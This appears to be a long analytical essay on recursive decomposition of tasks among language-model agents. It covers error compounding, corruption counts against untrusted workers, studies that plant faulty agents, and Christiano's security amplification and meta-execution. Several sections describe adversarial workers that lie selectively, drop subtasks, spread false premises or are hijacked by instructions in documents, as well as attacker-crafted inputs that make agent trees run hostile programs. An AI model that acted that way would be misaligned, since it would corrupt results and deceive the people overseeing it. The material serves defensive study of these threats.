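Let u be the chance that the model answers the original question correctly without splitting it. None of the accuracies can exceed 1, so A is at most d × m. Decomposing can therefore beat a direct answer only if d × m, the combined reliability of splitting and merging, is greater than u. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a model answers a question directly with 90% accuracy, splits it correctly 99% of the time and merges correctly 97% of the time. Then d × m is about 96%, so the condition holds. But with five subtasks at 95% accuracy each, the decomposed answer is right only 74% of the time. Each subtask would need an accuracy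 of about 98.7% to match the direct answer.

A second theorem in the paper requires every subtask to be easier to answer directly than the original question. This is true of the leaves, which the model answers directly, but it need not be true of a subtask that the model splits again. A subtask that the model could never answer in one step does no harm if the model can split it perfectly into easy pieces.

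The formula also assumes that the final answer is correct only if every subtask answer is correct, which is too pessimistic for some questions. One example in the researchers' prompts is finding the longest word in a list. In that task, as in other rankings, many subtask mistakes don't change the final answer.

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta. The main task was to take the letter at a given position in each word of a list and join the letters together. This task is an AND because every letter has to be right. They ran 100 lists at each of six lengths. The competing methods worked step by step without recursion. To use a similar amount of computation, they made several attempts at each list and chose the most consistent answer.

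When the prompts included examples of the same task, decomposition began to outperform the competing method somewhere between 20 and 50 words. When they included only examples of unrelated tasks, it did so between 10 and 20 words. These two crossovers aren't strictly comparable, because the competing method and the wording of the task also changed. In a second task, the model had to replace each word with its length and reverse the list, and the crossover came between 5 and 7 words.

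The researchers also measured how often Llama got each kind of step right on the letter task.

| Words in list | Examples in the prompt | Decompose | Solve | Merge | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Same task | 100% | 97% | 98% | 91% |
| 50 | Same task | 100% | 98% | 97% | 80% |
| 90 | Same task | 94% | 87% | 94% | 45% |
| 10 | Unrelated tasks | 100% | 93% | 99% | 85% |
| 50 | Unrelated tasks | 100% | 92% | 93% | 42% |
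| 90 | Unrelated tasks | 100% | 90% | 81% | 11% |

Splitting a list is easy, so d was almost always 1, and the losses came from solving and merging. The formula fits fairly well where it can be checked. At 10 words with unrelated examples, the researchers recorded 400 model calls for 100 lists, or four per list: one to split, two to solve the halves and one to merge. The formula predicts 0.93² × 0.99, or 86%, and the measured accuracy was 85%. At 20 words there were ten calls per list, which fits two rounds of halving. The formula then predicts 63%, but the measured accuracy was 71%, perhaps because mistakes clustered in the harder lists.

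Decomposition can outperform its competitor and still be of little use. At 90 words with unrelated examples, it did better than its competitor but gave a wrong answer 89% of the time. The condition on d × m was met there, since the product was about 81% by the measured averages. The many steps lower in the decomposition caused the high error rate.

### Repairing a bad subanswer during the merge

The formula assumes that a mistake survives every merge above it. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a sentence to the merge prompt instructing Llama to fix any mistakes it found in the subanswers. The merging model sees the parent question and the subtasks as well as the subanswers, so it can spot some faults. In the list-reversal task, for instance, a badly written reference to an earlier answer could leave a worker with an instruction to reverse a list but no list.

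When Llama detected such a fault, it tried to answer the parent question directly from scratch instead of correcting the subanswer, and the researchers counted a correct result as error recovery. This works with a probability of roughly u, the accuracy of a direct answer. On short lists u is high and the repair will often succeed, but those lists don't need decomposition. Suppose instead that the decomposed answer is right 42% of the time and a direct answer would be right 10% of the time. Even if the model detected every failure and never discarded a correct result, recovery would raise its accuracy only to about 48%.

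Llama is more likely to recover from wrong subtask answers low in the tree. A tree for 90 words contains merges that cover only ten words, and Llama can answer a ten-word question quite well without splitting it. But if a merge is easy to redo from scratch, that suggests the split below it was unnecessary.

A more useful repair would send only the faulty subtask back for another attempt, which keeps the question small. But the merging model would have to identify which subanswer was wrong. It could easily detect a missing list, but it could find one wrong letter in a string of 45 only by redoing the work. The addition experiments had a similar problem, because a parent that delegates the wrong sum gets back a number that looks normal.

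### Disagreement between a direct and a decomposed answer

A direct answer can also help detect errors. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models 1,433 questions that require several facts, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The models could not look anything up. Each model answered every question directly, then with a list of subquestions in one context, and then with each subquestion in a separate context. The researchers checked all the decompositions by hand to rule out bad splits as the cause of wrong answers.

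Smaller models often became much more accurate. Llama 3.3 70B went from 45.5% to 72.3% on one set of questions when it saw the subquestions in one context. But for GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were among the leading models of 2025, separate contexts lowered accuracy in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, by as much as 7.8 points. This extends Anthropic's 2023 result, in which answering subquestions in separate contexts lowered accuracy but still beat answering without reasoning.

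A model can know the answer to a question but not to its parts, because it can learn an association between the question and its answer without learning the facts that connect them. Madhwal and colleagues found cases in which a model answered correctly and then failed to supply the intermediate facts. A subquestion can therefore be harder for a model than the original question, and decomposing then makes the result worse even if the split is perfect.

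Comparing the model's direct and decomposed answers was more useful. The researchers had the model say "I don't know" whenever the two differed, and checked how well this caught wrong direct answers. For GPT-5.1, with the subquestions in one context, the test separated a wrong answer from a right one 65% to 81% of the time, depending on the question set, where chance is 50%. Asking the model whether it was sure did so 61% to 74% of the time. The difference was larger for Llama 3.3 70B. On one question set, the comparison caught 90% of its wrong answers, while asking caught 37%.

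Comparing a model's direct answer with its decomposed answer misses any error that appears in both. On one set of questions, GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer both ways, and asking it whether it was sure caught errors better. Disagreement also doesn't show which answer is correct. In 67% of the disagreements that the researchers tabulated for leading models, both answers were wrong. They also report that on one question set, GPT-5.1's correct direct answers were 42 times as common among agreements as among disagreements, but that ratio leaves out how many wrong answers also agreed. The method uses more than five times as many tokens as a direct answer.

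These questions each had a few subquestions and no recursion. For a large tree, the alarm has the same weakness as Llama's error recovery, because both depend on a direct answer. If a direct answer is right 5% of the time and a decomposed one 42%, the two can agree on the right answer in at most 5 cases out of 100, so the alarm would go off for at least 37 of the 42 correct decomposed answers. The editor could still use the alarm further down the tree, on subtasks small enough for a direct answer to be informative.

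### Models that discard their subtasks' reasoning

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, trained models to call themselves on subtasks of problems that need long searches. Each call opens a fresh context. When the call returns, the system deletes the working and passes only the answer to the parent. Yang et al. prove that these contexts can be exponentially shorter than a single context that does the same job. However, the proof assumes that the model carries out every step correctly, and the recursion may need to be exponentially deep, in which case even very rare errors would add up.

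Yang and colleagues acknowledge that errors may accumulate as recursion gets deeper. They argue that a chain of thought of the same length would have the same problem, and that deleting the working at least keeps a subtask's bad reasoning out of its parent and siblings. This seems right, but the wrong answer still reaches the parent, and the deleted working might have shown what was wrong with it.

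Their experiment with Go gives the argument some support. They trained small, same-sized models to work out who wins from positions on a 4 × 4 board, using the same exact proofs but different ways of handling context. On new positions, the recursive model reproduced the entire search correctly 91.8% of the time, against 73.4% for chain of thought. On searches longer than any in training, the figures were 38.5% and 1.0%. Small contexts helped, but the recursive model still failed to reproduce most of the long searches.

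Scoring only the final verdicts would have made the two methods look almost equally reliable. The recursive model named the right winner on 99.2% of the ordinary positions, and chain of thought did so on 96.9%. When the researchers counted a verdict only if the moves and subanswers behind it formed a valid proof, the figures dropped to 96.9% and 81.6%. Chain of thought had reached the right verdict without a valid proof on about 15% of positions. A win-or-lose answer has only two values, so a search that contains a mistake can easily end on the right one.

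The second experiment used logic puzzles that ask whether a set of conditions can all hold together. The model fixes the value of one variable, calls itself on the simpler puzzle that remains, and tries the opposite value if the answer is no. After training on easy and medium puzzles, a model with 3 billion parameters answered 98% of the easy ones and 95% of the medium ones correctly. On hard puzzles, which it had not trained on, it got 64%, where guessing would give 50%. Several much larger models scored between 46% and 53% on the hard puzzles, but they had no special training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from recursion.

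An impossible puzzle is an OR whose branches should all return no, so a single false yes makes the root answer wrong. In the basic design, a parent doesn't keep the wording of the question it delegated. The puzzle model also needed less isolation than this, so the researchers restored the wording and showed the original problem to every subtask. The parent then had the question as well as the answer, but it still had to accept the yes or no without checking it.

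## How far can one untrusted subanswer corrupt the result?

The error rate is the natural measure for random mistakes, but it is a poor guide to a worker who chooses where to be wrong, such as the leaf worker who lies only about a friend's invented source. Against such a worker, it is more useful to ask how many subanswers an adversary must control to change the root answer, and which ones.

### Counting the lies an adversary needs

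In a yes-or-no tree with given true answers at the leaves, the *corruption count* is the smallest number of leaf answers an adversary must reverse to reverse the root. This definition assumes for now that every merge above the leaves is correct.

The calculation starts at the leaves, each of which takes one lie to flip, and works upwards. To flip an AND from yes to no, the adversary only has to flip the child that takes the fewest lies. To flip an OR from yes to no, the adversary has to flip every child whose true answer is yes, so the lies needed for each are added together. When the true answer is no, the two rules swap.

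Suppose the true answer at every leaf is yes. The adversary can then flip an AND of 1,000 leaves by corrupting one leaf. A binary tree of 64 leaves has six levels of merging, three of AND and three of OR if they alternate from an AND at the root. Flipping an AND takes only one flipped child, while flipping an OR takes both, so each OR level doubles the number of leaves the adversary must corrupt, for a total of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8. In a tree of 27 leaves where each parent takes the majority answer of its three children, the adversary must flip two children per parent at each of three levels, which also requires corrupting 8 leaves.

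| Tree | Leaves | Lies needed | Sets of leaves of that size that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1,000 | 1 | All 1,000 |
| Alternating AND-OR | 64 | 8 | 128 out of about 4.4 billion |
| Three-way majority | 27 | 8 | 2,187 out of about 2.2 million |

In the AND tree, a false answer at any leaf reverses the result. In the other two trees, the adversary has to choose the leaves carefully, because eight false answers at random leaves would reverse the AND-OR tree's result about once in 35 million attempts and the majority tree's about once in 1,000.

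Reversing a single vote among all 27 leaves would take 14 lies. Arranging the vote in levels lowers this to 8, because the adversary needs only two of the three votes in each group it has to win and can ignore the other groups, as in a gerrymandered election. The share of leaves needed falls as levels are added. With ten levels, 1,024 lies among 59,049 leaves are enough, or 1.7%.

The same tree is extremely strong against an adversary who can't choose which leaves to control. If the adversary controls each leaf independently with probability p, it controls a parent with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is smaller than p whenever p is below one half. Even at p = 45%, the chance that it controls the root after ten levels is below one in a billion.

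Hopkins and Li (2024) proved a similar gap for a related problem in *Adversarially-Robust Inference on Trees via Belief Propagation*. The root of a tree has a hidden plus or minus sign. Each child copies its parent's sign with probability (1 + ε)/2, slightly better than a coin toss when ε is small, and an observer has to infer the root's sign from the leaves. When ε is small, an adversary who picks which leaves to alter can make this impossible by altering a share of them that shrinks towards zero as the tree deepens. If the leaves the adversary may alter are chosen at random, the standard method of inference tolerates a fixed share, up to a small multiple of ε, provided each parent has enough children, even if the adversary sees every leaf before deciding what to alter.

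The leaves in that problem are noisy copies of one value, while the editor's leaves answer different questions, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. Its practical lesson probably still applies. If 1,000 workers check one citation each and the editor assigns the citations at random, a single dishonest worker has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the invented source. Random assignment doesn't help when copies of one untrusted model answer every leaf.

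### When the true answer has a single line of support

A count of 8 is the best case for these two trees. If only one child of each OR that matters in the AND-OR tree is truly yes, the root is still truly yes, but it depends on eight leaves, and a false no at any of them reverses it. The majority tree has the same weakness. If the votes that matter all split two to one, the root's yes depends on just eight yeses among the 27 leaves, and the adversary needs to change only one of them to reverse it.

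A designer can build redundancy into the tree and still have none on a particular question. If a claim rests on one surviving document, the result depends on the subanswer from the branch that reads it. Adding other branches doesn't help, because honest workers on those branches will find nothing.

The number of false subanswers an adversary needs also depends on whether it wants a false yes or a false no. The earlier table implies that making an AND accept a bad report takes one false subanswer for each bad citation in the report.

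The editor has to calculate the count from the answers she received, because she doesn't know the true leaf answers. If that count is k, the root is right unless at least k leaves are wrong. With sixty-four yeses in the AND-OR tree, the root is right even if any seven of them are lies, assuming honest merges. In the citation check, one false yes among a thousand is enough to make the root wrong, but a "no" with 30 rejected citations is wrong only if all 30 rejections are false.

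### Sums, means and medians

When the answer is a number, one lie can shift it rather than flip it, and in a plain sum that shift can be any size. If the editor asks 1,000 workers how many minutes their citations will take and the honest total is 10,000, one worker who writes "1,000,000" makes the total useless.

Limiting the range of accepted answers fixes most of this problem. If the form accepts only values from a to b, replacing one of n values moves their mean by at most (b − a)/n. With 1,000 answers and a range of 0 to 60 minutes, one false answer moves the mean by at most 0.06 minutes and the total by at most 60. Ten people lying together can shift the total by up to 600 minutes, which would be inconvenient but would hardly ruin her schedule.

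The median usually moves little too, even when the estimates aren't bounded. With an odd number of estimates, one lie can shift the median no further than the next value in the sorted list. If the middle three of 999 estimates are 9.9, 10 and 10.1 minutes, one lie can move the median by at most 0.1 minutes. The median can move much further if the sorted list has a large gap in the middle. If 500 citations take 5 minutes and 499 take 40, the median is 5, and a single lie can make it 40. Adversaries would need to control 500 of the 999 estimates to set the median to any value they like.

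But the median can be a poor basis for estimating a total. If 900 short sources take 5 minutes each and 99 long ones take an hour each, multiplying the median by 999 gives about 5,000 minutes, less than half of the true total. The editor's estimate would be protected against false answers but badly wrong even if every answer were honest. She might do better to keep the bounded sum and accept the small, known error that a false answer could cause.

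It also helps to ask for a count. A single false subanswer can produce a false "no" when the editor asks whether every citation is right, but it changes the number of bad citations by only one.

### Why position matters

The counts so far assume that only leaf workers lie. An adversary who controls merging workers needs fewer. In the 64-leaf tree, the adversary needs only four workers directly above the leaves, two in the middle, or one just below the root. In the citation tree, the worker responsible for a part can misreport all 100 of its citations, including any that every honest worker below has rejected. Bounds are also looser higher in the tree. A leaf worker's estimate can't exceed 60 minutes, but a subtotal for 100 citations can be as high as 6,000 minutes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns of the same problem in groups of programming agents, where a lead agent's inaccurate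 summary can erase correct findings from the agents below.

A dishonest worker can make the verdict wrong even when every subanswer is correct, by deliberately leaving out subtasks, as happened by accident with the forgotten appendix. Suppose the worker in charge of a part with 100 citations passes on only 90, and the invented source is among the ten left out. Rechecking the subanswers won't help the editor, because they are all correct. Someone has to compare the list of subtasks with the question it came from. This is quick for citations, because they can be counted, but a question such as "what could go wrong with this plan?" has no known number of subtasks to check against.

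Whoever decomposes a question also writes the workers' instructions and can give them all the same false premise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* observes that an error may stay local when a coordinating agent checks its workers' answers against independent evidence, but may become global when the coordinator sends one corrupted premise to all of them. A vote among those workers then adds little, because they all started from the same corrupted premise.

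*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures in multi-agent systems to the agent responsible, attributes 18–29% of the failures in its dataset to agents that plan or coordinate. Bad planning is therefore common, but most failures began elsewhere, and the figure doesn't measure how much harm one bad plan does compared with one bad piece of work.

### When one harmful component spoils the product

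The root output is often a program or a plan rather than a verdict. Such an output can remain useful when some subanswers fail, but a single wrong subanswer can make it unsafe. Suppose 200 workers each write one function of a program that schedules medicines in a hospital. If the label-printing function fails, nurses can write the labels by hand and the program is still worth having. But children may get more than double the right dose if the function that converts pounds to kilograms is wrong, even though the other 199 functions work perfectly.

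A few failed functions make the program only slightly less useful. But safety is an AND over all 200 functions, because none of them may cause serious harm. The corruption count is therefore one for any function that can cause such harm on its own. If 1% of the workers are untrusted and each of them supplies something harmful, a program with 200 independently assigned functions has an 87% chance of containing at least one harmful part. A test that scores the share of working functions might still give that program 99% or more.

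One bad step can likewise ruin a forty-step plan, for example by destroying the only backup. Asking for several complete plans makes it more likely that at least one is good, but whoever chooses among them still has to recognise the harmful ones.

A designer can sometimes arrange the parts so that harm requires two faults. For example, the hospital might add a function that refuses any dose above the maximum for the patient's weight. The adversary then has to corrupt both functions, but only if the check gets the weight independently. If the check takes the weight from the faulty conversion, it will approve the overdose.

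### What happens when researchers plant a faulty agent

Several groups have planted faults in teams of language-model agents and measured the damage. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent at a time faulty in six existing systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The systems were linear, with each agent passing its work to the next; flat, with agents discussing the work as equals; or hierarchical, with both discussion and a higher-level agent, such as a judge. The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic puzzles, 100 translations and 80 comparisons of two texts, all scored from 0 to 100.

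The hierarchical systems lost 5.5 points on average, the flat ones 10.5 and the linear ones 23.7. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' smaller loss to the higher-level agent, which sees several agents' versions of the same answer and can recover from a bad one. A hierarchy that gives each worker a different subtask, as the citation tree does, lacks this redundancy.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the ranking. The faulty agent never gave the final output in any of the six systems, so the hierarchies always had an honest agent at the end. One linear and one flat system did only programming, the task that suffered most, which may have exaggerated the gap. The paper's conclusion gives different figures for the hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2% for its two ways of introducing errors, without reconciling them with the 5.5.

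Scores fell by 22.6 points in programming, 9.9 in arithmetic, 5.4 in text comparison and 4.7 in translation. Huang and colleagues attribute the larger drops to the greater rigour of code and mathematics, but the scoring probably contributes too. A program with one wrong line usually fails its tests and scores zero, whereas a translation with one wrong word keeps most of its marks, so program scoring behaves like an AND and translation scoring more like a mean.

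Errors of meaning did more damage than errors of syntax, which other agents spotted more easily. A few systems improved because an obvious planted mistake led another agent to demand a correction, which also fixed an existing mistake. A deliberate saboteur would presumably avoid obvious mistakes. The damage was largely reversible when other agents could recheck the work. One linear system's programming score fell from 76.2 to 43.3, then recovered to 75.0 when its agents were told to challenge each other and an extra agent reviewed every message.

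Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite ranking in *When Messages Go Wrong*. In more than 29,000 runs across 100 tasks, they delayed, dropped or damaged the messages between agents without changing the agents themselves. With these faults, flat groups completed 53.0% of their tasks, sequential groups 3.3% and hierarchical groups 3.2%.

Almost all of the flat groups' advantage appeared when the message handing evidence to the agent that checks it or makes the decision was lost. Flat groups then succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than the others. When earlier messages were lost or damaged, the difference was under one point. In the flat groups, the final agent could often get the evidence by another route. The measures Zhou and colleagues tested for protecting evidence also worked only while some route remained unaffected.

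The two studies agree more than their rankings suggest. Huang's hierarchies gave the judge several answers to one question, and Zhou's flat groups gave the decision-maker several routes to one piece of evidence. In both cases, the resilient systems were those in which a single fault left another source intact, and this seems to matter more than whether a system is called flat or hierarchical. This is the same corruption count, measured on real systems. Lost messages differ from false ones, though, and some are easier to notice. About a fifth of the failures Zhou and colleagues could classify gave no immediate warning, but the figure was 76% when part of a message was missing.

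Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared a fault in one agent's input with the same fault in the input that all agents share. They tested six workflows and three Qwen models on questions that combine facts from several documents. Accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average when the fault was in one agent's input, and by 16 to 27 when it was in the shared input. In a recursive decomposition, the first case corresponds to a wrong answer to one subtask, and the second to a false premise in the decomposition itself. Some of these systems had low accuracy even without the fault. One was right 38% of the time before the shared fault and 8% after it.

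Yu and colleagues also measured how much each agent's output changed when its input changed, then combined these measurements along the workflow to predict the change in the final output. The predicted and measured effects had an average rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the intermediate steps. An editor could perhaps test her workers one by one and estimate where her tree is most vulnerable. The method predicts only how far the content shifts, as judged by another language model, and a shifted answer can still be correct.

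### Unplanted errors and the role of the coordinator

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran single agents and four kinds of group on six benchmarks, in 260 configurations, without planting faults. They reported that groups of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while groups with a central coordinator amplify them 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how much more often the groups failed. The independent groups failed 63.0% of their tasks and single agents failed 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Groups with a coordinator failed 53.7%, nearly the same as single agents. An aggregator joined the independent groups' answers without comparing them, which is about the worst way to merge answers when a worker is untrusted.

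Two studies directly tested whether a fault higher in the hierarchy does more harm. Huang and colleagues made either the agent that gives instructions or the agent that writes the code faulty. In one system, the programming score was 25.3 with a faulty instructor and 29.3 with a faulty coder. In another, the scores were 22.0 and 26.8, respectively. The faulty instructor did more harm in both systems, as expected, but the differences were seven or eight problems out of 164.

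In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a far larger effect in two systems where a central agent directs several workers. A false claim spread to 100% of the agents in both systems when it started with the central agent, but to 15.9% and 9.7% when it started with a worker. However, they measured how many agents adopted the claim, and an agent can adopt a false claim without changing the final answer.

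On a web-research benchmark, Kim and colleagues found that strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one in all three model families. This seems to point the other way, but an untrusted coordinator, unlike one that is only weak, can put its mistakes where they do the most harm. An editor who has one very capable model and another that she trusts more might sensibly use the capable one at the leaves and the more trusted one at the root.

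## What if a subanswer misleads the agent that reads it?

A subanswer can change how the parent who reads it behaves, whereas the bad subanswers so far only gave her a wrong value, such as a false yes, to merge as usual. Suppose one source in the editor's report contains an eloquent essay arguing that citation checks ruin honest scholars. The leaf worker believes it, accepts the citation, and repeats the argument in a note to her parent. If the note convinces the parent, she may accept the other nine citations in the batch without looking at the answers. A language model may not need convincing, because it can obey an instruction it finds in a document. Counting the lies an adversary needs is of little use here, since one corrupted worker can corrupt others.

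### Making bad inputs harder to find

Christiano addressed this problem in 2016 under the name *security amplification*. He distinguished it from reliability amplification, which combines agents that rarely fail into a system that fails even less often. In the later *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines that on one day in a million he feels an irresistible urge to destroy the world. A large group of his copies would very rarely include two in that state at once, so the others could probably limit the damage. But if a clever argument can persuade him to commit sabotage, showing it to ten copies would persuade all ten.

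Security amplification therefore tries to make the clever argument harder to find. Christiano preferred to measure how hard bad inputs are to find rather than how common they are, because an attacker may find one quickly even if only one input in a trillion is bad. He also wanted each round of amplification to multiply the attacker's work. If an attack initially takes an hour to find, 20 rounds that each double the time raise it to over a million hours, while 20 rounds that each add an hour raise it to only 21.

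The method needs a starting agent that is already fairly secure. Christiano thought people qualified, although he expected them to be vulnerable in many ways, including to tricks, threats and flaws in the interface through which they give their judgments. A model that learns to imitate people will also imitate their bad reactions. One that learns to win their approval may be worse, because searching hard for approval tends to find cases where people approve of something they shouldn't.

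His plan was to train a model on a person's judgments, make it more secure through amplification, train another model on the result, and repeat. This would gradually remove the weaknesses that came from the person, but not those that the training itself introduced. Training probably introduced at least part of a language model's habit of obeying instructions in documents, since a human worker would rarely follow an order found in a footnote.

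Christiano proposed security amplification after an exchange with Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his scheme. Dai knew two ways to secure a computer system, proving it secure or finding its flaws before an attacker does. Christiano wanted protection only against attackers no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing power. Dai replied that this limit is hard to state precisely enough for a proof, and that an attacker even slightly smarter than the defenders will find flaws they missed. Security amplification was meant to get around these problems by removing flaws that nobody has identified.

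### How meta-execution works

Christiano proposed *meta-execution*, in which no agent sees the whole input. The basic unit is a *message*, made up of text and pointers to other messages or to agents. For example, "Does [source] support [sentence]?" is a message with two pointers. An agent that receives this message sees only those words unless it opens the pointers.

She can do four things: open a pointer, create a new agent, send an agent a message and read the reply, or give her own reply and finish. In the citation check, she might ask a new agent which paragraph of [source] discusses the subject of [sentence]. The agent delegates the search and returns a pointer to the paragraph. Without opening it, she sends it to another agent and asks what the paragraph claims. That agent splits the paragraph into sentences and passes them on. Eventually a worker reads a few words but knows little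 about the rest. Agents can also assemble the final output from the answers to tiny questions, such as what its first character is, which are themselves broken into yes-or-no questions.

Each time an agent opens a pointer or sends a message, it uses one unit of a fixed budget, and it must give some of that budget to any agent it asks for help. Nobody can alter an existing message, so an agent that asks for a sorted list gets a pointer to a new list, and the old one stays as it was. Likewise, when a worker answers a question, the system keeps both the copy who has seen the question and the original who has not. This helps security because a corrupted agent can't rewrite what others are reading, and a clean copy of it still exists.

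In this arrangement, agents mostly read the work of other agents, who try not to create anything that would mislead a reader like themselves. An attacker controls only the original input, so to corrupt an agent higher up, the attacker has to get harmful content through every agent who rephrases it on the way. Christiano hoped this would make attacks harder, but he wasn't sure people could do useful work this way at all, and he thought it would be difficult to tell whether security had improved.

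### A magic phrase, a compelling argument and a broken intuition

Christiano tried the idea on three imaginary weaknesses. In the first, an agent fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". Meta-execution can split a sentence containing the phrase into words and give each word to a different agent. Other agents then build the meaning from pointers, for instance as a claim that [someone] is not doing [activity]. They can work with this claim without any of them seeing the three words together.

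In a harder version, the agent fails if it merely thinks of the phrase, and an agent that knows the topic is card games might well think of it. Since the agent doesn't know which phrase to avoid, Christiano suggested that it choose its wording partly at random. The attacker then has to create a situation in which an agent is likely to produce the exact phrase by itself. This defense works only for unusual phrases. If the phrase were "one more", some agent would soon use it, and Christiano conceded that nothing could be done for an agent that fails on such common words. Even an unusual phrase will occasionally appear by chance in a very large tree, and he left those cases to reliability amplification.

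Splitting text into words does not protect against an argument that is more convincing than it should be, because someone eventually has to judge the argument. The agents would have to judge it indirectly, by asking whether [conclusion] follows from [first premise] and [second premise]. Christiano proposed testing whether an argument has persuaded someone unfairly by asking whether she would still think she should have been convinced if she fully understood how it happened.

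When the agents use this test, one of the steps may be misleading, in which case they can split that step further. Alternatively, every step may look fine while the overall pattern of reasoning is bad. An attacker might then find an argument that convinces a reader and still looks convincing when she reviews how it convinced her, and when she reviews that review. More rounds of amplification would not help against such an argument, so the effort needed to find it limits how secure the system can become.

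Christiano found it hard to think of a plausible example and doubted that such an argument would count as unfair. One possible example is a doctrine that explains every doubt as a symptom of the doubter's bias. Even if the doctrine is wrong, it can survive repeated review because each reviewer has already accepted that explanation.

He thought that experiments with people could show whether they can judge arguments indirectly. Ought's film-review study was fairly close to such an experiment, and its results were discouraging because judges who saw only one step often didn't notice that key evidence was missing.

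In the third case, a person has a quick reaction to a question and can't break the reaction down or explain it. Most such reactions may be sound, but an attacker can build an argument around one that isn't. Christiano suggested asking the question in many random variants, checking abstractly for reasons to distrust the reaction, looking at reactions to similar questions, and treating the result as one piece of evidence. A thought experiment that makes an action feel extraordinarily important would then have some influence without settling the matter.

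These precautions work if the weakness lies in one particular wording. They are less useful if the intuition itself is wrong, because then all the variants give the same wrong answer. Christiano wasn't sure there would be any grounds for calling this a weakness, but sometimes there clearly are. Most people feel that two people in a group of 23 are unlikely to share a birthday, whether the group is office workers or football players, but the chance is slightly above one half. An agent that can calculate the chance can correct the intuition. Christiano's doubt is more reasonable for moral questions, where no such calculation is available.

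### How small the pieces have to be

*Universality and security amplification* tries to make the idea more exact. Christiano imagines a random process for choosing questions and calls the probability that it produces a question Q µ(Q). He defines the complexity of Q as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

so that rarer questions are more complex. Suppose the simplest question that can corrupt a person has complexity k_A, and agents can split any question at least that complex until every piece is simpler. Then no individual receives a question complex enough to corrupt her, and an attack on the group has to be more complex than an attack on one person. A group built from such groups should be harder still to attack.

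This requires subquestions to be simpler than their parents. Half the time, the random process picks a question and then one of its N subquestions. So if a subquestion Q′ can come from several parents Q₁, Q₂ and so on, µ(Q′) is at least the sum of their probabilities divided by 2N, and Q′ is simpler than any parent that contributes less than 1/(2N) of that sum. With 16 subquestions per question, the limit is 1/32, so each subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about its parent. "When did [event] happen?" leaves out a lot, because it could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. "Is [this argument for sabotage] right?" reveals too much about its parent if the worker has to open the pointer and read the whole argument.

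Christiano was certain that his definition of complexity was not the right one, but he used it to guess how many different questions workers could safely receive. He would feel fairly safe with 10⁸ and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰. He did not know where between those numbers attacks would start to appear. He estimated that ten people could generate about 2 million test questions a year, and that a little selection would make these questions 10 to 1,000 times as likely to contain an attack as random questions.

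William Saunders, another alignment researcher, worked out how little a worker could read at once if there were only 10⁸ to 10³⁰ possible inputs. His examples in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) include phrases of two to seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000, and 6 to 24 pixels of a grey image. He called a worker with this restriction a *low-bandwidth overseer*. A *high-bandwidth overseer* can spend between 15 minutes and a day on an input and read as much of it as she likes, as the workers in the citation tree do.

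A table listing the low-bandwidth overseer's answer to every possible input could replace her. This is good for security, because a team could in principle check the whole table. At Christiano's rate of about 200,000 questions per person per year, 500 people could check 10⁸ entries in a year. But being replaceable by a table also means that low-bandwidth overseers can do a task only if enough copies of the table could do it. Saunders concluded that people would first have to work out explicitly how to reason in tiny steps, and that the system would learn this explicit method instead of learning to reason from people. He became more nervous about Christiano's approach once he understood that it relied on low-bandwidth oversight.

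Some skills are lost when tasks are split this way. Dai gave the example of translation, since a person can translate a sentence without being able to explain how, and may need to see all of it. Christiano accepted that after enough splitting, the system might no longer be able to translate French and could only recommend a dictionary, but he hoped it could still learn to use outside help, including human translators, safely. Dai then argued that knowing how to be helpful might be a similar skill. If so, the loss is much more serious, because a worker who sees only a few words may be safe from manipulation but unable to tell what the user would object to.

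### Can the tree run an attacker's program?

Christiano later added a note to his 2016 proposal, in which he said that he still thought the basic approach plausible, but that it was now clear meta-execution could not work on its own. In *Prize for probable problems*, in March 2018, he offered $10,000 for criticism of his whole approach. Dai won $5,000 for his points about learning to be helpful in small pieces, and the commenter Eric Langlois won $3,000 for an objection to meta-execution.

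Langlois observed that meta-execution is *Turing complete*, meaning that agents can use it to run any program, given a suitable description. They could keep the program's memory behind one pointer and its current position behind another. Langlois feared that an attacker could write an input that made the agents run the attacker's program. Each agent would see only a harmless step, such as replacing one symbol with another, but together they would produce whatever output the attacker wanted. A budget doesn't solve the problem, because even a short program can do harm.

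He acknowledged that a system built with meta-execution need not let its input take control like this, but he suspected that any system able to answer general questions would. Programmers have often made simple systems Turing complete by accident. In an attack called *return-oriented programming*, the attacker chains together fragments of the program already on the machine, without adding any code. An attacker might use the agents' ordinary habits in the same way.

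Christiano described the objection as an intuition for why security amplification is likely to be harder than people might think. It doesn't prove that the attack would work. A tree can safely run an attacker's program if every agent treats the output as the program's output rather than a colleague's judgment. The danger is that an agent merging or shortening answers may drop the label that identifies the output's source, without knowing that it mattered.

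Langlois's comment also includes a point from Saunders. Designers might have to accept that harmful inputs exist and hope that they are hard to find or rarely work. But agents who see less are also worse at noticing an attack. If an attacker spreads a manipulation over three chapters, a reader of the whole report might see what the chapters have in common, while workers who each read one paragraph would find nothing odd. Small pieces may thus protect each worker but make the whole system easier to attack.

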